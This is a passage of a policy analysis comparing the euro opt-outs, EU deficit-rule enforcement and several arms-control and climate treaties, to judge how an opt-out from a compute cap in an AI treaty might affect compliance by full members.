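|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Opt-out | Own currency, tied to the euro |
| Britain | Opt-out | Kept the pound and left the EU in 2020 |
| Sweden | Duty to join after passing the tests | Own currency |
| 13 states that joined the EU from 2004 | Duty to join after passing the tests | Nine use the euro, four do not |

Fifteen states, including Greece, which joined late, have been outside the euro with a duty to adopt it. Ten of them have done so, while neither of the states with an opt-out has. This is limited evidence for giving every state the same final obligation, because many of the ten wanted the euro anyway, and some, including Estonia, Lithuania and Bulgaria, had already tied their currencies to it and had little monetary independence left to lose. The duty has had no visible effect on governments that did not want to join. A common obligation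 in an AI treaty would therefore need a fixed date, or conditions that a reluctant state could not choose to fail.

Research on EU exemptions in general shows a similar split. Schimmelfennig and Tekin found that almost 90% of the exemptions that came with enlargement had expired by early 2023, while more than 40% of those that came from deeper integration, in matters such as currencies and borders, were still active. Enlargement exemptions usually have an end date or a condition, and older members often impose them on poorer newcomers, for example to keep the newcomers' workers out for a few years. A state that others have shut out generally wants to get in, so these figures are not evidence that an expiry date would bring in a great power that had asked to stay out.

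The number of active exemptions had fallen to 61, the lowest since the EU expanded eastwards in 2004, partly because Britain, which had held a seventh of them, had left the EU. Supporters of opt-outs hope exemptions will end without the country leaving.

### What the exempt states lost

Britain and Denmark gave up their votes on the currency, and they also lost influence because they were left out of informal meetings. From 1998 the finance ministers of the euro states met separately as the Eurogroup, usually just before the meeting of all EU finance ministers. Gordon Brown, Britain's finance minister, wanted a seat but did not get one. During the euro crisis the Eurogroup made many decisions that affected the whole EU.

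The political scientist Rebecca Adler-Nissen studied how British and Danish diplomats worked around their opt-outs in justice and home affairs. Her research suggests that exempt states can keep their influence and credibility if they remain active and constructive. Denmark, for example, chose to accept all of the Fiscal Compact, the 2012 treaty on budget discipline that followed Cameron's veto, although it did not have to because it was outside the euro. Schimmelfennig and Tekin think Denmark's cooperation on exchange rates, borders and policing makes it much less of an outsider than its legal position suggests.

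An exempt state can also keep benefits that full members want to reserve for themselves. London remained a leading centre for trading in euros, and in 2011 the ECB tried to require clearing houses that handled a lot of euro business to be in the euro area. Britain sued, and an EU court struck down the policy in 2015 because the treaties had not given the ECB the power to regulate clearing houses. If the full members of an AI treaty want to withhold benefits from opted-out parties, the treaty should explicitly allow it.

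### How the euro's members kept the deficit rules

In the final stage, states had a binding duty to avoid excessive deficits, which in most years meant keeping deficits within 3% of GDP. In 1997 governments added the Stability and Growth Pact, which set deadlines for each step of the deficit procedure and penalties of up to 0.5% of GDP a year. The remaining states thus agreed on stricter terms several years after granting the exemptions, whereas critics of opt-outs worry that an exemption will lead to looser ones.

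Ministers failed to enforce those terms when France and Germany broke them. By late 2003 both countries had deficits of around 4% of GDP, and the Commission recommended moving to formal notice, the last step before sanctions. On November 25 the ministers put both procedures on hold instead. Dermine and Larch (2023) call this a procedural trick and the first major blow to governments' 1997 commitment to enforce the rules rigorously. The Commission went to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in 2004 that ministers could not suspend the procedure on their own terms, but also that they could not be forced to adopt the Commission's recommendations. In 2005 governments revised the pact to take more account of economic conditions.

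Greece broke the rules with false figures. It had qualified for the euro by reporting a 1999 deficit below 2% of GDP. In 2004 a new government and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, revised that figure to 3.4%, above the limit. The Commission then proposed giving Eurostat the power to audit national accounts, but member states refused. In October 2009 another new Greek government raised its estimate of that year's deficit from 3.7% of GDP to 12.5%, and the final figure was above 15%. The revision helped set off the euro crisis, and Eurostat got stronger powers in 2010.

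Other states sent accurate figures and still exceeded the limit. The New Statesman (2011) published a count by the economist Charles Wyplosz covering the 13 years from 1999. Ten of the first 12 euro states went over 3% at least once. Germany did so in five years, France in seven, Italy in eight, Portugal in ten and Greece in every year.

Researchers at Germany's ifo Institute counted breaches across the whole EU, including states outside the euro, while Britain was still a member. They found 165, of which recessions excused 51, according to City A.M.'s *The UK is among worst offenders for breaking EU’s budget rule*. The countries with the most and the fewest violations were:

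| Country | Currency | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| France | Euro | 11 |
| Greece | Euro | 10 |
| Portugal | Euro | 10 |
| Poland | Own | 10 |
| Italy | Euro | 8 |
| Hungary | Own | 7 |
| Germany | Euro | 5 |
| Ireland | Euro | 5 |
| Estonia, Finland, Luxembourg | Euro | 0 |
| Denmark, Sweden | Own | 0 |

The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker* scores every EU state each year on four budget rules covering deficits, debt, spending and the budget balance adjusted for the business cycle. From 1998 to 2021 the average state complied slightly more than half the time. Euro states did slightly worse than the rest, by a statistically significant margin. Compliance varied far more with debt, from 33% of the time in states with very high debt to 67% in those with low debt.

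In 2025, 11 states exceeded the 3% deficit limit, while Denmark was one of five in surplus, according to Statement's *Most EU Countries Breach Deficit and Debt Rules* (2026). By June 2026, three of the six states outside the euro (Hungary, Poland and Romania) and seven of the 21 inside it were in the deficit procedure.

### Whether the opt-outs caused the breaches

Full members of the euro often broke their promises, but there is little reason to blame the opt-outs. Italy cut its deficit from around 10% of GDP in the early 1990s to 2.7% in 1997 so that it could join, but many governments became less disciplined once they were in. Britain and Denmark had their opt-outs throughout both periods, so the opt-outs do not explain the change. A better explanation is that entry was the main reward for discipline, and after 1999 the other states had no practical way to take it back.

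The reasons governments gave also had little to do with the opt-outs. France and Germany pointed to slow growth and the savings they had promised. There is no well-known case of a euro government defending its deficit by citing the British or Danish exemption. This is fairly weak evidence, because that would have been an odd argument for a finance minister to make. Britain was still supposed to aim for a deficit below 3%, and its exemption from fines gave France no economic reason to borrow more.

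At least in the euro's case, large members that broke the rules without punishment caused much more of the resentment that critics expect from an exemption in an AI treaty than exempt states did. Governments directed their complaints about unequal treatment at France and Germany. The Netherlands, Austria, Spain and Finland opposed suspending the deficit procedure against the two countries in 2003, and Portugal had recently made painful cuts under the same procedure.

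Britain and Denmark are the most useful comparison because both faced the deficit procedure without its sanctions. Their records differed sharply, which suggests that the missing sanctions did not matter much. The ifo researchers ranked Britain among the worst offenders and found no violations by Denmark. Britain was in the procedure from 2008 to 2017, and its deficit reached about 10% of GDP in 2009. Ministers also opened a procedure against Denmark in 2010, when it expected a deficit above 5%, but the actual deficit was much smaller.

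Denmark's fixed exchange rate probably explains part of the difference, since heavy government borrowing might make investors doubt that the krone would hold its value. Denmark's stricter promise on deficits probably mattered less, because it carried no stronger penalty than Britain's. Two countries are too few to prove anything, but their records suggest that domestic reasons for restraint mattered more than the threat of a fine.

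The threat of fines was not very credible even for full members. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Compliance and enforcement* reports that between 1997 and 2012 ministers rarely gave governments formal notice and never imposed financial penalties. In 2016 the Commission proposed cancelling fines against Spain and Portugal, and the ministers agreed. Raziye Akkoc of Agence France-Presse writes that the Commission has never levied fines for deficits because it fears the political consequences and the harm to a struggling economy.

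France and Germany were also better able than small countries to get the Commission's criticisms softened before ministers adopted them. In 2016, an interviewer asked Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the Commission, why France had received so much leeway, and he said it was because it was France. Even with its opt-out, Britain could also soften criticism of its budget because it kept its vote on the earlier steps of the procedure. Negotiators of an AI treaty could prevent such influence by having inspectors, rather than other governments, decide whether a state has breached the treaty.

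Recessions account for many of the remaining breaches, because they reduce tax revenue and raise spending on unemployment benefits. In 2007, just before the financial crisis, more than 80% of EU states complied with the rules on deficits and debt. Compliance then fell sharply, though the opt-outs had not changed. Training a large model is more deliberate than running a deficit, so a government that broke a compute cap would have less of an excuse.

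Some of the rules also invited small violations. From 2011 the EU tolerated deviations of up to 0.5% of GDP from its limits on spending and on deficits adjusted for the business cycle. The average deviation among states that broke those rules then moved towards 0.5%, which suggests governments treated the tolerance as part of their allowance. Developers might do the same if inspectors ignored training runs slightly above a compute cap.

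Poor data made enforcement harder, most obviously in Greece. After the Greek crisis the EU introduced separate fines for misreporting, and it fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 and Austria about €27 million in 2018 because regional authorities had misstated their accounts. These fines were small, but governments had been unwilling to fine each other at all for borrowing too much. An AI treaty could similarly have a separate penalty for false reports, which could apply to opted-out parties as well as full members.

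None of this rules out a small effect of the opt-outs. All the euro states joined a monetary union from which Britain and Denmark were exempt, so they cannot be compared with similar states that joined a union without exemptions. The slightly lower scores of euro states do not settle the question either, because those states had more debt to begin with and each chose whether, or at least when, to join.

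### Why an AI opt-out could do more damage

No full member has broken its promise to use the euro. Even Greece stayed in 2015, when some other governments were discussing its exit. Leaving would cause bank runs and make debts in euros harder to repay, so the commitment is largely self-enforcing. A government that breaks the deficit limit, by contrast, benefits from the extra spending immediately, while other countries bear some of the risk. A compute cap is more like the deficit limit, because a developer that exceeded it would gain a better model while much of the danger would fall on everyone else.

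Britain's opt-out also did the members very little harm. They could trade in euros with each other whether or not Britain kept the pound, and France's decision to give up the franc did not make the pound more powerful. The nearest thing to a competitive threat was the pound's fall of roughly 30% against the euro between mid-2007 and the end of 2008. Irish shoppers crossed into Northern Ireland for cheaper goods, and Ireland's finance minister told them it was their patriotic duty to shop at home. Shops near the border lost business, but Ireland did not seriously consider leaving the euro over it.

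Britain's exemption from the euro gave the euro states much less reason to reconsider their own commitments than an unrestrained AI power would give its rivals. The euro states tolerated the exemption for two decades, but that is weak evidence that the members of an AI treaty would tolerate an exempt rival for even two years.

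## What arms-control and climate treaties show when a major state stays out

Members of several arms-control and climate treaties accepted limits that did not bind every state, and they had more to fear from the unbound states than the euro area did from countries that kept their own currencies. Most of the unbound states had never joined the treaties. Of these treaties, only the Kyoto Protocol and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exempted some of their own parties from the limits, so they are the closest equivalents to an AI treaty with an opt-out.

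### The Kyoto Protocol

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels from 2008 to 2012. Developing countries, including China and India, joined without limits. They still had to report on their emissions, and they could host projects that cut emissions and sell the resulting credits to countries with targets. China became the largest seller. Its position was much like that of a party that opts out of the final stage but still shares in its benefits.

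This exemption helped keep the United States out. In July 1997, before negotiators had finished the text, the Senate voted 95–0 against any agreement that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the economy. President Clinton signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it. In the White House's *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig* (March 2001), George W. Bush rejected it because it "exempts 80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would seriously harm the economy. It is hard to tell how much the exemption mattered by itself, because senators who disliked the cost could object to China's terms without opposing climate policy in general.

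The other industrial countries went ahead, but without the United States they needed Russia to ratify the protocol. It could take effect only if the industrial countries that ratified it were responsible for at least 55% of the group's 1990 emissions. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the EU agreed terms for its entry into the World Trade Organization.

*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that all 36 countries that fully took part complied. Nine of them emitted more than their targets allowed and made up the difference with credits from elsewhere. Climate Strategies reports that an editorial published with the study found emissions in the EU and Japan at least 20% below central projections made after 1997. The 2008 recession accounts for some of that gap. The collapse of Eastern European industry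 after 1990 had also left several countries far below their limits without any effort, although the group as a whole would have complied even without these reductions.

Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, announced in December 2011 that the country was leaving the Kyoto Protocol. He said the protocol could not work because it did not cover the United States and China, the two largest emitters (DW's *Quitting Kyoto* (2011)). But Canada had known about both gaps when it ratified in 2002. Since then, a government much less sympathetic to the protocol had taken office, and Kent said that Canada had been announcing since 2006 that it would not implement Kyoto (IISD 2011). Canadian emissions were more than 35% above their 1990 level (AFP's *Canada's Kyoto withdrawal under fire from China* (2011)), compared with a target of 6% below it.

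Leaving also saved Canada about C$14 billion, or $1,600 per family by Kent's estimate. Canada would have spent most of this money on emissions credits from other countries. Climate Action's *Canada formally withdraws from Kyoto Protocol* calls the sum penalties, but Kyoto had no fines. The absence of major emitters probably made withdrawal easier to defend, but the cost and the change of government did more to cause it.

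Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol but remained a party to the UN's underlying climate convention. The UN's climate chief, Christiana Figueres, reminded it that it still had legal obligations under the convention (UN News' *Canada's withdrawal from Kyoto Protocol regrettable*). Canada had been a full member of both agreements, and in effect it gave itself an opt-out from the more demanding one. If an AI treaty put its final stage in a separate protocol, full members could likewise leave the protocol while staying in the treaty.

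The missing emitters had a clearer effect on the second round of targets. Canada, Japan and Russia said in 2010 that they would not accept new targets, according to Dawn's *Canada withdraws from Kyoto Protocol* (2011). Japan argued that an extension without the United States and China would be neither fair nor effective. Japan still met its first target, so the absence of its main competitors affected its willingness to accept a new target but not its compliance with the existing one. Kent then cited these refusals to justify Canada's withdrawal, claiming that Kyoto's coverage had just fallen from under 30% of world emissions to under 13% (International Business Times' *Canada Out of Kyoto Protocol, Cites Failure of Climate Change Treaty*).

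The EU and a few others accepted targets for 2013 to 2020 anyway. In 2015 governments replaced the division between bound and exempt countries with the Paris Agreement, under which every party chooses its own target. The United States has left that agreement twice, and Finke notes that no other country has followed. But the agreement demands much less. Only 57 of its 194 parties had submitted their latest targets by September 2025, seven months after the deadline.

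### The missile treaty that did not bind China

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month*. China never joined the treaty and built a large arsenal of these missiles. In 2017 the commander of American forces in the Pacific told Congress that about 95% of the missiles in China's rocket force would violate the treaty if China belonged to it.

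The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in August 2019. When Donald Trump first announced his intention in October 2018, he cited Russian cheating and complained that China was not bound by the treaty (Congressional Research Service, 2019). The official explanation then narrowed to Russia, which had fielded a banned cruise missile, and the Department of Defense (2019) called the withdrawal a direct result of Russia's violations. But the day after the withdrawal took effect, the defence secretary, Mark Esper, said he wanted to place new missiles in Asia quickly to counter China, according to an Agence France-Presse report listed in NDTV's *Inf Missile Treaty*.

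Russia's violation was probably the main reason the United States withdrew, at least for the timing. The United States had publicly accused Russia of it since 2014, and its NATO allies supported the withdrawal. China had been free to build these missiles throughout the treaty's 32 years, and the United States had stayed in during most of China's build-up. China's arsenal did give Washington less reason to save the treaty, and neither Washington nor Moscow made a serious effort to do so.

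States outside the treaty may also have contributed to the violation itself. In 2007 Vladimir Putin said that Russia would find it difficult to stay in the treaty while countries near its borders developed the banned weapons. The United States and Russia invited other states to join that year, but none did. According to the United States, Russia began testing the banned missile in 2008. Critics of opt-outs predict this sequence, but Russia has always denied the violation, so it has never had to give a reason for it.

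Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, as its text provided, so the United States had to rely on intelligence and needed years to convince its allies. If inspections under an AI treaty lapsed, full members would face the same difficulty and have much less time.

The American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a simpler example of a government leaving a treaty because of states outside it. Finke recounts that Bush justified it by the need for defences against terrorists and "rogue" states. Bush did not accuse Russia, the only other major party, of anything.

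### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an account of the treaty's first 30 years in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, reports that 179 countries had ratified by September 2026 but the treaty was still not in force. A handful of governments have been able to hold it up for three decades because every state on the list must ratify.

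Russia ratified the nuclear test ban treaty in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023. Putin said he wanted to bring Russia into line with the United States, and Russia said it would not test unless the United States did (Reuters' *Putin revokes Russia's ratification of nuclear test ban treaty* (2023)).

Russia openly cited the United States' failure to ratify the nuclear test ban treaty as its reason for withdrawing its own ratification in 2023. But the American position had not changed since the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, so it cannot explain why Russia acted when it did. *Russia 'Deratifies' Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Kuramitsu, 2023) links the decision to worsening tensions over the war in Ukraine. CISAC's *Russia's move to de-ratify the nuclear test ban treaty signals Putin's aggravation* interprets it as an attempt to punish the West for supporting Ukraine. The American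 position gave Russia a respectable justification for something it probably wanted to do for other reasons. A full member of an AI treaty could likewise use another state's opt-out to justify weakening its own commitment.

Nuclear testing has almost stopped. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and only North Korea has openly tested since. But in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Trump accused Russia and China of testing already, which they deny. IPPNW, an international association of doctors against nuclear war, maintains in *30 years later* (2026) that every signatory is complying.

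In November 2026 Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organisation, still described his task as keeping the moratorium alive. At the time, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were practising inspections in Namibia, according to Коммерсантъ's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026).

Restraint has lasted partly because the United States has not used its freedom to test. Its last nuclear explosion was in 1992. It has data from more than a thousand tests, against about 45 for China, so a new round of testing would probably help its rivals more. About 300 monitoring stations would detect any sizeable explosion within hours, and other states could respond. A clause releasing full members from an AI cap would rely on a similar threat of a response. But more training would extend an AI leader's advantage, while the United States already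 has all the test data it needs and would gain little from more testing.

### The mine ban and Russia's neighbours

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines forbids their use, production, stockpiling and transfer "under any circumstances". The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined, but for more than two decades the members still carried out most of their commitments. Ninety-four members have destroyed their stocks, over 55 million mines in total, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025*. Greece and Ukraine missed their destruction deadlines by well over a decade.

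Some states outside the Mine Ban Treaty behaved almost like members. The United States, for example, used the banned mines only once after the treaty took effect, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024 (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*).

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. Finland's government announced two weeks later that it intended to leave too. All five countries gave formal notice between June and August, and the last withdrawal took effect in February 2026. The ministers argued that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" (Polish Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence*,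 2025). They did not complain that Russia had never signed, which was already true when their countries joined.

Their armed forces had recently given different advice. A Latvian military assessment in January 2024 opposed withdrawal, and the army's commander said more efficient and modern weapons were available. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that Estonia did not currently need to leave. Finland's forces had said in 2022 that they did not consider the mines critical. Russia had already used mines extensively in Ukraine before the Latvian and Estonian assessments, so its mine use alone does not explain the decision.

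The withdrawals may have been as much a political signal as a military requirement. The ministers wrote that they were sending a clear message that their countries would use every necessary measure. Doubts about American protection had also grown after Trump returned to office in January 2025. Governments bordering Russia may have found it easier to leave together, though Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty and criticised the departures.

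Ukraine could not withdraw because the treaty does not allow a state to leave during an armed conflict. Instead, it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, arguing that Russia's invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances. The other parties replied that the treaty permits no suspension. They expressed only "regret" over the five withdrawals, a response that Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and others thought too weak.

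The withdrawals have not spread more widely. The treaty had 162 parties in June 2026, according to DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence*. Most of them have no hostile neighbour that might invade, and many have their own minefields to clear. The states that left had an unusually dangerous rival outside the treaty, and full members of an AI treaty would be more like them than like the remaining parties.

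Supporters of opt-outs could argue from the same events that an opt-out might have preserved some of the five states' obligations. Because the treaty bars reservations, the five could recover the right to use mines only by giving up all their obligations under it, including their legal duties to report and clear mines. Finland, Lithuania and Poland also plan to produce mines. An opt-out would still have had to remove the ban on use, which is the treaty's most important obligation.

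### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's permanent privilege

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons because each had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The other parties promise never to acquire such weapons and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civilian nuclear material. Despite these unequal terms, the treaty has about 190 parties, although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

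The five nuclear-weapon states accepted some obligations in return. They may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states acquire them. They and other technologically advanced members must help the rest use nuclear energy peacefully, and all parties must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The five do not have to accept the inspections required of the others, though all allow some voluntarily. An opted-out party under the illustrative AI treaty would get a worse deal, because it would have to admit inspectors.

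Most non-nuclear states had good reasons to accept these terms. They could not have built a nuclear weapon soon, and they did not want their neighbours to build one. Capable states such as West Germany and Japan were under American protection, so the exemption belonged to a country that was defending them. Membership also made nuclear trade easier. Finke attributes their acceptance of intrusive inspections to fear of nuclear war, which was much more widespread in the 1960s than fear of AI is among governments today.

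The exemption worked least well where an exempt state was a direct rival of a non-exempt one. India fought a border war with China in 1962, and China tested a bomb two years later. India refused to join a treaty that would let China keep nuclear weapons and forbid India to have them, and Indian officials later called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". When India tested in 1998, its prime minister cited China in a letter to Clinton. Pakistan then tested in response.

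Non-nuclear members also complain that the five nuclear-weapon states have not kept their promise to pursue disarmament. World stockpiles have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to around 12,000, but mainly through agreements between Washington and Moscow. The last of these, New START, expired in February 2026. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) reports that nuclear-armed states continued to resist disarmament commitments and spent more on their arsenals in 2026. The NPT's review conferences in 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document.

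When the non-nuclear states agreed in 1995 to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, they gave up the threat to let it lapse, which had been their best means of putting pressure on the five nuclear-weapon states. Many later turned to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of its 95 signatories has any.

So far this resentment has driven very few states to leave. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, in 2003, and it blamed American hostility and the inspectors, not the privileges of the five nuclear-weapon states. Several members, including Iraq and Libya, broke the rules with secret weapons programmes, but regional enemies and their own leaders' ambitions explain those programmes better than anger at unequal terms does.

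The benefits of membership have also become less exclusive. In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology, under American pressure, exempted India from their rule against supplying states that do not accept full inspections. India gained access to civilian nuclear trade without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons. Full members of an AI treaty could face the same pressure to sell chips to an important ally that had opted out.

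### Rivalry, visibility and benefits

The five treaties differ in how threatening the free states were, how easily others could detect cheating and what a state lost by leaving:

| Treaty | Main states left free | Rivalry between free and bound states | Visibility of cheating | Benefits tied to membership | What members did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | China and India exempt, United States absent | Moderate, mostly through trade | Good, but data arrived years late | Few | 36 complied, Canada left, others refused new targets |
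| INF Treaty | China absent | High | Poor once inspections ended | The other side's restraint | Russia violated it, the United States left |
| Test ban | United States and China, signed but not ratified | High | Good, except for very small tests | Few | Russia revoked ratification but has not openly tested |
| Mine ban | Russia, China and United States absent | High for Russia's neighbours, low for most others | Good for widespread use, poor for hidden stocks | Some help with clearance | Most complied, five left |
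| NPT | Five exempt, India, Pakistan and Israel absent | Low for most members, high for a few | Fairly good, with inspections | Nuclear trade and technology | Most complied, North Korea left |

Rivalry seems to matter most. Members that were not direct rivals of the states not bound by the limits usually kept their promises for decades, even when they resented the inequality. The serious losses came from Russia's neighbours, from the United States and Russia themselves, and from India's refusal to join the NPT. Canada is the main exception, and its large shortfall against its emissions target is enough to explain why.

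Easier detection may explain why the test ban has lasted better than the INF Treaty, even though both involved the same nuclear powers. A government that can detect a test within hours does not need to test first as a precaution. The United States had less assurance under the INF Treaty because missiles can be hidden. But the two treaties also differ in other ways, and five treaties are too few to separate these influences with confidence.

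If a compute cap exempted the United States or China, rivalry would be high, seeing who complied would depend heavily on inspectors, and the benefits would depend on who controlled the supply of chips. Such a cap would be closer to the INF Treaty than to the NPT unless the inspections were very good.

### Absence and negotiated exemption

The governments that complained made little distinction between a state that refused a treaty and one that the treaty exempted. When Kent explained Canada's exit from Kyoto, he named the United States and China in the same sentence, although the United States had refused the protocol and China was a party with a negotiated exemption. This supports the view that competition does more damage than the wording of an opt-out, since both countries' emissions posed the same problem for Canada.

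Exemptions mattered more before governments joined than afterward. American senators objected in 1997 to the climate terms for developing countries, and India objected to the privileges in the NPT. Neither the United States nor India joined the treaty in question. This suggests that an AI opt-out would be most dangerous before the remaining powers had ratified. If an opt-out for China kept the United States out of the final stage, or the reverse, good compliance by the other members would do little to make up for that country's absence.

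Exempting a state could also make it harder for full members to leave the treaty legally than if that state had never joined. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under narrow conditions, one of which is that the parties did not foresee the change. Finke thinks that an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members in AI might qualify. But full members could hardly claim that they had not foreseen this if they had written that state's right to continue into the treaty. Ukraine's failure to persuade the other members of the mine-ban treaty suggests that full members should not rely on this argument in any case. Full members would need an explicit right to withdraw or suspend the cap.

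A negotiated exemption, however, lets the other parties ask for something in return. Under the NPT, the five recognized nuclear-weapon states promised to pursue disarmament negotiations, and the non-nuclear members can still invoke that promise, even if they think it has been kept badly. China was not a party to the INF Treaty, so it had made no commitments under it that other states could invoke.

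The long periods of restraint in these cases are a poor guide to how long an AI cap would last. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania went without mines for about two decades, and Finland and Poland for more than ten years. Each could start making or buying them again soon after leaving, and Russia had not gained a lead in mine technology that they couldn't match. An AI developer that paused for two years while a close rival continued might never catch up, so its government would have to decide much earlier whether to stay.
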